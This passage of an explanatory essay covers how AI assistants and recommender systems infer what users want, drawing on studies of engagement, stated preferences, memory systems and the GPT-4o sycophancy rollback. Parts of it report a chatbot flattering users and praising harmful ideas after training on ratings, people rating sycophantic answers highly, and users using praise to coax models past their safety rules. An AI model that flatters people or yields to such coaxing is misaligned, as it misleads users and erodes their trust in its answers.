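The company can't diagnose the problem from the length of his visits, because he would also watch eight videos on average if $p$ were 0 and better videos had raised $q$ to 0.875. His net benefit would then be 8 instead of 2.

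Moreishness isn't always harmful, because videos that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. If raising $p$ from 0 to 0.5 also raised $v$ from 2 to 2.4, his net benefit would grow from 5 to 6. Engagement can also be misleading without any impulsive behaviour. For example, people may watch a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough.

The company could learn more by asking users how many videos they had meant to watch. If a user says five and the log records eight, the three extra videos imply a moreishness of 0.75. The company could also ask users how satisfied they are and check whether satisfaction is higher after longer visits. It should ask both questions straight after a visit.

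The model shows how more use could mean less benefit, but not how often it does. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers induced people to stay off social media. These people didn't appear less happy, and some appeared happier, which is hard to explain if all the time they usually spent there was worth it to them. But people want more from social media than happiness. Some may use it to keep up with the news even if the news makes them miserable.

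*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* tested more directly whether people valued the time they spent on recommended content. It compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more. But with these recommendations they felt that their time was less well spent, didn't feel better off, and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. The study tested only recommendations, not social media use as a whole. It does show that people can enjoy something more without feeling it was a better use of their time, so an assistant should decide which of the two it needs to ask about.

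### Reacting to what one dislikes

People also engage with things because they object to them. An angry reply to a post counts as engagement, and a system that treats all engagement as approval will show the person who replied more posts of the same kind.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter in February 2023 to test whether an engagement-based feed shows people what they say they want. They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order. For each one, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, what emotions it expressed and how it made them feel.

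Overall, people rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the algorithm's political tweets a little lower than chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. If these measures followed bell curves, a political tweet picked by the algorithm would be angrier than one from the chronological feed about 70% of the time, and participants would prefer it about 45% of the time.

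Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, so time spent and stated preferences conflicted for political tweets. The audit didn't record whether participants engaged with the particular tweets they rated, so it is evidence about what the algorithm selects, not about whether individual users contradicted themselves. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

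In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the same platform under its new name, but looked at people's values instead of their opinions of single posts. In September and October 2024, 715 American users rated the importance of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. An AI model then labelled the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed. Epstein and colleagues calculated how well each user's ranking of the values matched the values' ranking in those posts.

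Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted when selecting from those posts correlated slightly negatively with people's own, with an average of −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, the correlation was again negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans, so the mismatch doesn't seem to affect everyone.

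The kind of engagement made a difference:

| Engagement | Match with own values, Democrats | Match with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly liked and reposted what agreed with their values, but their replies showed almost no such pattern. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, yet X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. They haven't tested this explanation causally, and the evidence on individual replies is thin because the data included only 961 labelled acts of engagement by 149 people. If 6.8% of these were replies, there were about 65.

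Comments by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, lend the explanation some support. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier said that predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts that provoke anger. He said X had recently made predicted replies count 15 times as much when the post came from a friend, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The 2024 figures may therefore no longer describe the feed.

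Stanford University's public summary of the study, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, goes too far in stating that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. People in the study were less likely to like or repost such content. A better lesson for designers is to treat each kind of engagement separately, because a repost is usually better evidence of what someone values than a reply is.

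### Young adults' news feeds

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked Americans aged 18 to 24 about the difference between what they engage with and what they want to see. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight new posts from the same categories and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted such content in an ideal feed. Half the posts came from low-quality sources, such as unreliable news outlets and conspiracy sites.

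The participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them more. This is weak evidence about young adults in general, because the analysis covers only 20 interviewees, whom Kim and colleagues had selected for showing a gap between their coins and their engagement. To qualify, participants had to engage with a low-quality post after giving its category no more than one coin. Selecting people this way produces some of the difference.

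Only 4 of the 38 otherwise eligible people showed no gap, but this is weak evidence that gaps are nearly universal, because the test for a gap was easy to meet. Sharing the coins equally would give each post 1.25, so a person who gave a category one coin was hardly rejecting it. Someone could also react to a dubious post out of curiosity or to disagree with it.

The interviews are more useful for explaining how people understand the gap between what they choose and what they want. One participant liked a single conspiracy post and then got many similar ones. When the interviewees arranged a news feed for a fictional user, they put trustworthy sources near the top. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than random orderings did. But they were designing a feed for somebody else, and may have chosen what they thought a good citizen ought to read.

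### Can behaviour alone reveal a mistake?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that, without further assumptions, even an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation cannot learn both what that person wants and which mistakes they make.

They describe a person as a combination of two things: a *reward function*, which states how much the person values each outcome, and a *planner*, which turns those values into actions and contains all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour:

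$$\text{planner}(\text{reward function}) = \text{behaviour}$$

The difficulty is that any reward function can produce any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Suppose the traveller always takes the later train. At least four explanations fit:

- She wants to arrive 95 minutes early and plans perfectly.
- She wants to arrive 125 minutes early but always underestimates the queue.
- She wants to do the exact opposite of what she does, and always picks the worst option by her own standards.
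- She wants nothing in particular and takes the later train regardless.

All four predict the same behaviour, so further observation can't separate them. An assistant that can't rule out any reward function also can't protect itself by acting cautiously, because whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They show that, in any reasonable programming language, the extreme explanations are among the simplest. The explanation that the traveller wants exactly what she does needs a program that contains little more than a description of her behaviour. The sensible explanation, that she wants more time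 but misjudges queues, probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how large her errors are and when she makes them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but do not prove it.

Simplicity is also no help in distinguishing a sensible explanation of a person's behaviour from one that reverses her goals. If a program that models someone who pursues her goals fairly well is 1,000 lines long, a few more lines can reverse both the goals and the way she pursues them without changing her behaviour. An assistant that accepted the reversed version would try to give her the opposite of what she wants.

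People rule out the possibility that the traveller is trying to miss her flights and failing, because they already have ideas about what humans tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call such ideas *normative assumptions* and argue that a system needs some too.

One kind of assumption concerns how people make mistakes. The noisy-choice formula, for instance, assumes that people are more likely to choose options they value more, which excludes the mirror image. It works well if mistakes are random but fails if they lean one way. Suppose the man with the cat videos chooses "one more" over "stop" 80% of the time. The formula then implies

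$$u(\text{one more}) - u(\text{stop}) = \frac{\ln 4}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is how reliably he picks the better option. The result is positive for any positive $\beta$, so the system must conclude that he wants another video, however much he regrets it. A system that also allowed for impulsiveness could reach a different conclusion, but only because its designer had decided that impulsiveness exists and what form it takes.

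Designers can also make assumptions about which choices deserve more trust. Beshears and colleagues suggest favouring choices that people make without a default, after long experience or with relevant training. People's confidence can also help identify which choices to trust, since investors who chose low-fee index funds were more confident in their choice than those who chose expensive ones.

A third kind of assumption states which parts of a person's behaviour count as preferences. An economist could estimate how much risk the traveller accepts and how heavily she discounts the future, then treat her attitude to risk as a preference and her impatience as an error. The economist can estimate from the data that she gives the future half weight, but has to assume that half is too little.

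People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that judgements of rationality differ between cultures and individuals, and that people sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument.

### The case for trusting choices

Economists distrust what people say they want, as they distrust questionnaires in general. A man can tick "documentaries" on a sign-up form without having to watch any, and ticking it lets him think of himself as someone who does. His stated preference may be an aspiration he doesn't intend to act on. The employees who planned to save more and didn't may have procrastinated, but some may have just given the answer that sounded responsible.

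Actions can help to separate a serious wish from an idle one. In the United States, 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year because they were trying to quit. Going without cigarettes is hard, so these attempts make the stated wish more credible. Similarly, an assistant should take the traveller's wish for an earlier start more seriously if she regularly sets an early alarm, even if she then switches it off.

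Giving people what they say they want could also narrow what they see. In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues re-ranked about 20 tweets for each participant and kept the ten that the participant said they most wanted to see. The result was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's own selection. But almost all the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

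This doesn't prove that stated preferences create echo chambers. The feed was chosen from only 20 tweets, half of them picked by an engagement algorithm, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed was much less hostile and didn't show people more of their own side. Kim and colleagues' interviewees, who had a politically balanced set of posts, produced feeds about as mixed as the engagement-based one. Even so, Epstein told 404 Media that feeds based on values could become "value echo chambers".

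Defenders of revealed preference also object to anyone overruling people's choices. They can cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because if behaviour alone can't show what people want, it can't show that a choice was a mistake either. An expert who calls a choice a mistake is relying on assumptions that the person who made it may not share. Beshears and colleagues list many errors in people's choices, but would still choose consumer autonomy over government paternalism "without hesitation". They would let governments offer advice, including defaults that people can easily reject, only when several ways of measuring people's true interests agree. When the measures conflict, they want the government to withdraw.

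An assistant could apply a similar test before suggesting an earlier train. If the traveller sets early alarms, says she hates rushing and chooses the earlier train whenever she books a week ahead, the assistant has good grounds to suggest one and let her refuse. If it has only a record of 95-minute arrivals and a general belief that people underestimate queues, it would do better to tell her how long the queue is.

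## What do AI assistants infer from conversations and computer use?

AI assistants get evidence that a news feed seldom gets, because people often tell a chatbot in words what it got wrong. An assistant may also see which requests they rephrase, which sentences of a draft they delete, when they abandon a chat and, if they allow it, everything on their screen. To use these signals, it has to interpret a reaction, form a general belief about the user, keep that belief up to date and decide when to apply it. Each step has a typical error, illustrated here with more invented episodes from the traveller's life:

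| Step | Typical error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret a reaction | Reading politeness or fatigue as approval | She answers "fine, thanks" to a 5 a.m. departure because she wants to go to bed |
| Form a belief | Mistaking a one-off for a trait | She books a cheap hotel for her cousin, and the assistant records that she likes cheap hotels |
| Keep it up to date | Keeping an outdated preference | She used to want two hours at the airport but now has a pass for the fast security lane |
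| Apply it | Carrying a preference into the wrong context | She lets the assistant book work trips without asking, so it books a family holiday the same way |

### Praise, complaints and silence

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled the feedback in 109 real conversations with chatbots. The labels covered praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, correcting it, and asking for something the answer had left out. Later in a conversation, more than half of users' messages contained feedback. Users often complained but rarely gave praise.

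Some of the praise was also misleading, because people tended to praise a model for going along with inappropriate requests. On a website where people compare chatbots, many users were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules and used praise to encourage it. Training a model to repeat whatever earned praise would make it easier to manipulate.

Complaints can be ambiguous too. Wu (2026) points out in *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement* that someone who rephrases a request may be unhappy with the answer or may still be working out what to ask. Silence is even harder to interpret and, like an unchanged default, is weak evidence. If 90% of satisfied users and 70% of dissatisfied ones close a chat without comment, an assistant that initially considers satisfaction and dissatisfaction equally likely should be only 56% sure that a silent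 user was satisfied.

For the same reason, "thanks" is weak evidence from a person who thanks everybody. There seems to be little research on how often such thanks are mere politeness.

An assistant also has to recognise feedback. Liu and colleagues had the AI model GPT-4o-mini label the feedback in whole conversations. It found only 36% of the feedback that people had identified, and 39% of the messages it labelled as feedback contained none. Newer models probably do better.

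Liu and colleagues then tested whether feedback could improve two small language models. Training them to favour praised answers and avoid criticised ones gave mixed results. They also had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers, either from scratch or using the user's complaint, and trained the small models on the rewrites. Using the complaint gave better results in three of four comparisons on short questions, but worse results in all four on longer and harder ones, in one case lowering the score from 51.7 to 31.8. This is possibly because the harder questions stated clearly what the person wanted, and a model that had learned to guess at unstated wishes followed clear instructions less closely.

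### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers often pool feedback from many users to train a single model for everyone, so a misreading can affect all of them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case involving sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which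 had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and gave no figures separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

The updated ChatGPT model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), it praised almost any idea, however impractical or harmful.

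OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that measured sycophancy, and it launched the update anyway. A larger trial would probably have given the same misleading result, because a larger sample does not correct a systematic error such as a leaning towards agreeable answers.

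The release finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between several default personalities. The later account added tests for sycophancy before release, an optional trial phase for volunteers, and a commitment to block a launch over bad behaviour even when users' ratings look good.

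### Do people rate flattery highly?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, one with hypothetical situations and one with live chats. In both, participants rated a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's. They also trusted the sycophantic model more, both to be capable and to be moral.

Two more recent studies suggest that people like agreement more than open flattery. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) showed people a range of answers, from critical to extremely sycophantic, about conflicts at work and in private life. People rated neutral or mildly supportive answers higher than critical ones, but ratings mostly fell once the flattery became obvious.

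*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with one instructed to be objective and two instructed to be sycophantic. People rated the objective assistant lowest. Its average rating for respect was 3.66, against 4.47 for the more sycophantic of the two sycophantic assistants. It scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the ordinary assistant scored 4.41 and 4.26. Neither sycophantic assistant scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already agreeable enough. A developer who trains on such ratings would still be teaching the model to avoid unwelcome answers.

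*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback from users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower people in ways they would regret received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. This may show that immediate ratings are a poor guide to what people would want on reflection, but some people may really want to leave decisions to an AI.

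### Building a model of one person

A personal assistant needs beliefs about its own user as well as a model trained on everybody's ratings. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a system that forms such beliefs from almost anything on a computer, including screenshots, notifications and emails. It works in three steps:

1. An AI model reads the new material and writes statements about the user. It gives each one a confidence score from 1 to 10 and estimates how quickly it will go out of date.
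2. The system searches for related statements it has already stored, favouring recent ones.
3. It revises the old statements and their confidence scores in the light of the new ones.

If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, for example, the system can infer with certainty that the user has been invited. It may also infer that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, but with a confidence of only 4, because there is nothing about a suit in the invitation.

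In another example, the system inferred a trait from occasional acts. It recorded with a confidence of 6 that the user periodically looked at ice cream recipes while writing, and then, with the same confidence, that the user had sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. From these it concluded, with a confidence of 10, that the user was "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes". The user, who is the paper's first author, admits to a weakness for ice cream, but two uncertain statements are weak grounds for that much confidence.

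In the first evaluation, 18 people, most of them recruited at a university, let the system read their last 200 emails and then judged a sample of its statements. They considered 76% of the statements correct, including every one that had the highest confidence. Shaikh and colleagues also tested *calibration*, which means that a system is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. They used the Brier score:

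$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the system's confidence in statement $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $y_i$ is 1 if the statement is correct and 0 if it isn't. A perfect score is 0. The system scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 for a version that couldn't search its earlier statements.

Shaikh and colleagues call this well calibrated, but a system that gave every statement a confidence of 76% would have scored about 0.18 (0.76 × 0.24). In a second evaluation, the system watched five people's screens for five days. Participants judged 79% of its statements correct, but its Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.17 it would have got with a constant confidence of 79%. Most of the error came from low confidence in true statements. For an assistant that acts on its beliefs, underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, but the confidence scores shouldn't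 be treated as probabilities.

Participants decided what was correct, so errors in self-knowledge could affect these figures. The mistakes they noticed often came from reading too much into a narrow record. Some models overemphasised a hobby or a recent purchase. One person's model included, with fairly high confidence, a personal interest inferred from a phishing email.

### From habits to needs

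An accurate record of someone's habits can lead an assistant to give the wrong kind of help. If a student often has a chatbot do her homework, an assistant that relies on her habits will offer to do more of it, although she may want to learn the subject. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to infer the motives behind such behaviour.

Zhao and colleagues' system starts with plain observations of what a person did. An AI model then groups observations that conflict or form a pattern, and proposes a motive for each group, which they call an insight. One observation can belong to several groups. The system does this for each day separately, then repeats it with the insights from different days, which helps it distinguish a lasting motive from one that appeared only once.

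In one example, a researcher called Amy asks ChatGPT to comment on a draft. ChatGPT rewrites the text, and she replies "let's stick to refining. this is too pretentious". She also repeatedly changes ChatGPT's wording to match her own tone. The system infers that she wants AI to speed up her writing but that this conflicts with her strong personal voice. An assistant could use this inference to suggest small edits instead of new drafts.

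In the first evaluation, nine people recorded their screens for at least four days and then rated statements about themselves from −3 to 3. The insights scored an average of 1.17 for revealing something important about who the person was, while statements from Shaikh and colleagues' system scored −0.37. The insights scored lower on accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). That difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08), but with so few people, this doesn't show that the two methods are equally accurate. People readily accept vague descriptions of their personality as true, so a harder test would mix in insights written about somebody else.

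In the second evaluation, 12 other people rated 140 actions that an AI agent proposed for 35 of their tasks. Half the proposals drew on insights about the person and half only on details of the task. On a seven-point scale, the proposals that drew on insights scored 4.60 for meeting people's underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for the others. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. This suggests that knowing someone's motives helps an agent meet their underlying needs. It doesn't show that latticing is the best way to identify those motives, because the other proposals didn't draw on a competing model of the person.

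Inferring motives also leaves more room for judgements the user doesn't share. In one insight, the system described a participant's cooking with friends as being in tension with his research, and treated this as a problem. He agreed about the tension but didn't see it as a problem. The system had made a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Another participant found that several insights about her were skewed because the system had watched her only during spring break.

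### Finding a preference when it matters

Many assistants store past messages and search them for passages that resemble the current request. This is a poor way to choose between an old preference and a new one. Suppose the traveller once said that she likes to have two hours at the airport, and later said that 90 minutes is enough now that she has her fast-lane pass. When she asks for a car to the airport, both messages are relevant to her request, even though the first is out of date.

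Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences*, propose choosing messages by how much they help to produce the right answer. For a request $q$, an earlier message $c$ and the right answer $a$, the score is

$$\log p(a \mid q, c) - \log p(a \mid q)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to the answer. If the message raises that probability from 25% to 75%, the score is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. If the message makes no difference, the score is 0. A working assistant doesn't know the right answer in advance, so Qin and colleagues trained a model on solved examples to predict which messages would help.

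With one of the two language models tested, this method answered an average of 84.9% of questions correctly across four benchmarks, compared with 65.6% for the best existing memory system. Training on questions of the same kind may explain part of the gain. In a narrower comparison, choosing the training examples by this score instead of by resemblance improved results by as much as 8.8 percentage points.

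Preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as whether it should ask before acting, may be even harder to learn. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well assistants learn them with MemPABench, a simulation of 99 sessions over four months. The four simulated users are based on characters from American television comedies, with their names and workplaces changed. Each user has 14 preferences, each with one setting for work and one for private life, which sometimes differ. The users react to what the assistant does but don't name the setting they want. Five of each user's settings change during the four months, for example after the assistant sends a message too early.

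Li and colleagues combined four memory systems with four AI models. One system keeps notes in a file that the assistant always reads in full. The other three (Mem0, MemOS and a simple search of the raw messages) look up stored passages that seem relevant. The table shows how often the assistant chose the right setting, averaged across the AI models. The second column counts only preferences that differ between work and private life, and the assistant had to be right for both contexts. The third counts only settings that changed, and the assistant had to be right before and after the change.

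| Memory | Right setting | Right at work and in private | Right before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Simple search | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| Notes in a file | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |

Random guessing would get 45.2% in the first column, so the three search-based systems did little better than guessing and no better than having no memory. The notes added 9.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 15.6.

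The search-based systems mostly failed to find the preferences. In a sample of 334 decisions, they gave the assistant a relevant preference 7 times, while the notes did so in 60 of 111. In one case, a user had objected to an unrequested reminder from the assistant, and all four systems had stored the objection. But the simple search returned the reminder without the objection, and Mem0 and MemOS returned other events. With all three, the assistant chose to keep contacting the user unprompted.

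The notes helped the assistant keep up with changes but made it worse at telling work preferences from private ones. In 27% of the cases where the two differed, it applied the preference from one to the other. For instance, one user asked in a private session to deal with one task at a time. The assistant noted this as a general rule and then followed it at work, where the user wanted something else.

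An assistant that has been told a preference may still not act on it. When Li and colleagues told the AI models the right setting, the models chose it about 99% of the time. But for the five settings hardest to follow, such as keeping answers short, only 59% of their replies fitted the setting. The models seem to have strong defaults, and most of their wrong choices matched what they did without any memory. Real users may react differently from the four simulated ones, and some will simply say what they want.

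### Does remembering improve the answer?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked 87 people to compare pairs of answers to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal memories they had supplied, and the other didn't. When the AI model was instructed to use memories where relevant, people preferred the personalised answer in 38.7% of cases and the other in 41.9%. When it was encouraged to use them wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. Personalised answers had a small lead, 43.3% to 40.6%, when the model was told to use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer.

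The comparisons show that people often don't want an assistant to use what it knows about them. For example, someone who once asked for an explanation suited to her profession may later want a general overview of a different subject. The comparisons don't show how useful memory is in general, because they included only questions for which memory had changed the answer substantially.

Developers could easily miss this if they rely on automated evaluation. Where people had a clear preference, they chose the personalised answer 45% of the time. Two AI judges chose it 67% and 81% of the time.

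People's own choices weren't very reliable either. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer in only 68% of them. Even when they had strongly preferred one answer the first time, they chose it again only 74% of the time. A single rating therefore contains a lot of random error, and an assistant shouldn't store a lasting belief based on one thumbs-up.

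### Which inferences do users accept?

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) adapted Shaikh and colleagues' method to ChatGPT histories and showed 18 regular users what an AI model could infer about them. The participants rated 215 inferences and considered 77% accurate. They were mostly curious, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

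People's comfort with an inference depended on how surprising it was as well as how intrusive. Average comfort was 3.17 for inferences that people found intrusive but had expected, and 1.74 for those that were both intrusive and surprising. The surprising ones made people wonder how the system could have known. People thought 23 of 166 accurate inferences weren't useful for the system to know, and some accurate inferences exposed things they wanted to keep private, such as unpublished research.

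People often objected when the system treated a task as a fact about them. It assumed that a detail in a pasted job advertisement was true of the applicant, and it inferred an interest in acting from a brainstorming session for a business course. One woman, whose single request the system had treated as a habit, wanted to be able to reply, "I only asked you one time."

Acceptance also depended on who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act on the person's behalf. People were less comfortable with inferences about relationships than with inferences about interests. Monteiro and colleagues caution that their participants were few and unusually familiar with AI. The inferences also came from the researchers' own system, so ChatGPT may not make or store the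 same ones.

Participants wanted four kinds of control:

- correcting or deleting a false inference;
- keeping an accurate one but limiting who can use it;
- letting an inference expire when the task is over;
- approving an inference before it goes to another company, and approving actions that outside tools take because of it.

Approving everything would soon become tiresome, and people may stop paying attention, as some of Shaikh and colleagues' participants did when they forgot that the system was watching their screens. Monteiro and colleagues suggest showing each inference with the messages it came from, which would make mistakes easier to spot. If the traveller sees "likes cheap hotels" next to the booking she made for her cousin, she can delete the inference in a few seconds.

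## How much does a population average say about one person?

A newly installed assistant has no chats, screens or past trips to learn from. If a traveller asks it for a car to the airport the same day, it still has to pick a time. The obvious choice is the average across all travellers, which is 120 minutes before departure.

### The best guess about a stranger

Suppose the assistant plans for $c$ minutes, while the user would like $X$. If users' wishes have a mean of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the expected squared error is

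$$E[(X-c)^2] = \sigma^2 + (\mu - c)^2$$

The assistant can't change the first term, and the second is zero when $c = \mu$. The mean is therefore the best guess by this standard, and its typical error equals the spread between people. In the airport example, that spread is 30 minutes, assuming that travellers generally arrive when they want to. If preferred arrival times follow a bell curve, the default is wrong by more than half an hour for about a third of users and by more than an hour for about one in twenty.

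Collecting more data hardly improves a prediction about one person. A company that surveyed a million travellers would know the average almost exactly, but its typical error for a new user would still be 30 minutes. For the same reason, a slightly inaccurate average does little harm. If the assistant used 110 minutes when the true mean was 120, its typical error would rise only to $\sqrt{30^2 + 10^2}$, or about 31.6 minutes.

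Squared error treats ten minutes too many and ten minutes too few as equally bad, which is wrong if ten too few means missing a flight. If each minute too few is three times as bad as each minute too many, the best default is the time that 75% of travellers would find long enough, which is about 140 minutes. Clatterbuck and colleagues raise a moral version of this point. Treating people as more cautious than they are may be better than treating them as bolder than they are, which would be a reason to move the default away from the average.

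An average can also suit nobody. Suppose half of all travellers check bags and want 150 minutes, while the other half want 90. The mean is still 120 and the standard deviation still 30, but everybody is 30 minutes from the default. If people tolerate an error of up to 15 minutes, a default of 120 would satisfy 38% of them under the bell curve but none here. A default of 90 would satisfy half, and asking about bags could satisfy everyone.

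### Where benchmarks come from

A benchmark inherits any systematic errors in the answers or recorded choices behind it. The sample may also be unrepresentative. Many experiments on risk have used students, and Hofstede's widely used data on national cultures come mainly from IBM employees. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, used representative samples totalling 80,000 people in 76 countries, which hold about 90% of the world's population. To measure willingness to take risks, they combined a general self-rating with five hypothetical choices between a lottery and a sure sum. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider these the most extensive data of their kind, but Gallup collected them in 2012, so an assistant that uses them now assumes that attitudes haven't changed since.

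Some benchmarks don't measure what a developer might take them to measure. For example, the World Values Survey asks which qualities are especially important for children to learn, and one option is thrift. Across 60 countries, the thrift item had a correlation of only 0.09 with Falk and colleagues' measure of patience, even though it looks like a possible measure of the same trait.

It can also be hard to say which group a user should count as part of. The traveller is a woman, a monthly flyer, a resident of her city and the owner of a fast-lane pass, and each of these groups has its own average. Members of a narrow group probably resemble her more, but the assistant will have data on fewer of them. If their wishes have a standard deviation of $s$ and the assistant averages $n$ of them, its typical error for her is

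$$s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

Suppose the narrow group has a standard deviation of 28 minutes instead of 30, but the assistant has data on only six members. The typical error from using the group's average is then 30.2 minutes, slightly larger than the error from using the average for everybody.

Patterns also differ between populations. In the mostly rich OECD countries that Falk and colleagues surveyed, middle-aged people were more patient than the young and the old. In the other countries, patience declined from youth to old age. An assistant that learned from the OECD countries to treat middle-aged users as more patient than young ones would be wrong in the other countries, where the young were more patient.

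### What belonging to a group adds

Take two groups of equal size whose means are $d$ standard deviations apart, measured by the spread within each group. Each group's mean is then $d/2$ from the overall mean, so differences between the groups contribute $d^2/4$ to the variance, while differences within them contribute 1. The share of the variance that group membership explains is

$$\frac{d^2/4}{1 + d^2/4} = \frac{d^2}{d^2+4}$$

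To find the new typical error, multiply the old one by the square root of the share that remains unexplained.

| Difference between the means ($d$) | Variance explained | Typical error, down from 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 29.9 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 29.1 |
| 1.0 | 20% | 26.8 |
| 2.6 | 63% | 18.3 |

The last row corresponds to an estimate of the height difference between men and women cited in *Are Women Really More Risk-Averse than Men?* (Nelson, 2012). Few differences in what people want are nearly as large.

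Countries differ in their average preferences, but these differences explain little of the variation among individuals. Falk and colleagues compared willingness to take risks across all 2,850 possible pairs of countries and found a significant difference in 78% of them. With a typical sample of 1,000 people per country, even modest differences are easy to detect. But differences between countries made up only 9.0% of the total variation in willingness to take risks, and 13.5% of the variation in patience. If airport arrivals followed the same pattern as risk, knowing a user's country would cut the typical error from 30 minutes to 28.6.

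These percentages are somewhat too low, because random errors in people's answers are counted as differences within countries. If only half the variation in the answers were real, the share for risk would double to 18% and the typical error would fall to 27.2 minutes. Falk and colleagues are confident that the true share is no more than 50% for any of the preferences they measured.

Combining several characteristics helps a little more. Country, sex, age and self-rated skill at maths together explained 17% of the variation in willingness to take risks. For the travel assistant, that would mean a typical error of 27.3 minutes.

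### Are women more cautious than men?

Clatterbuck and colleagues mention that an AI agent could act more cautiously for women, because women tend to be more risk-averse. Researchers disagree about how large that tendency is.

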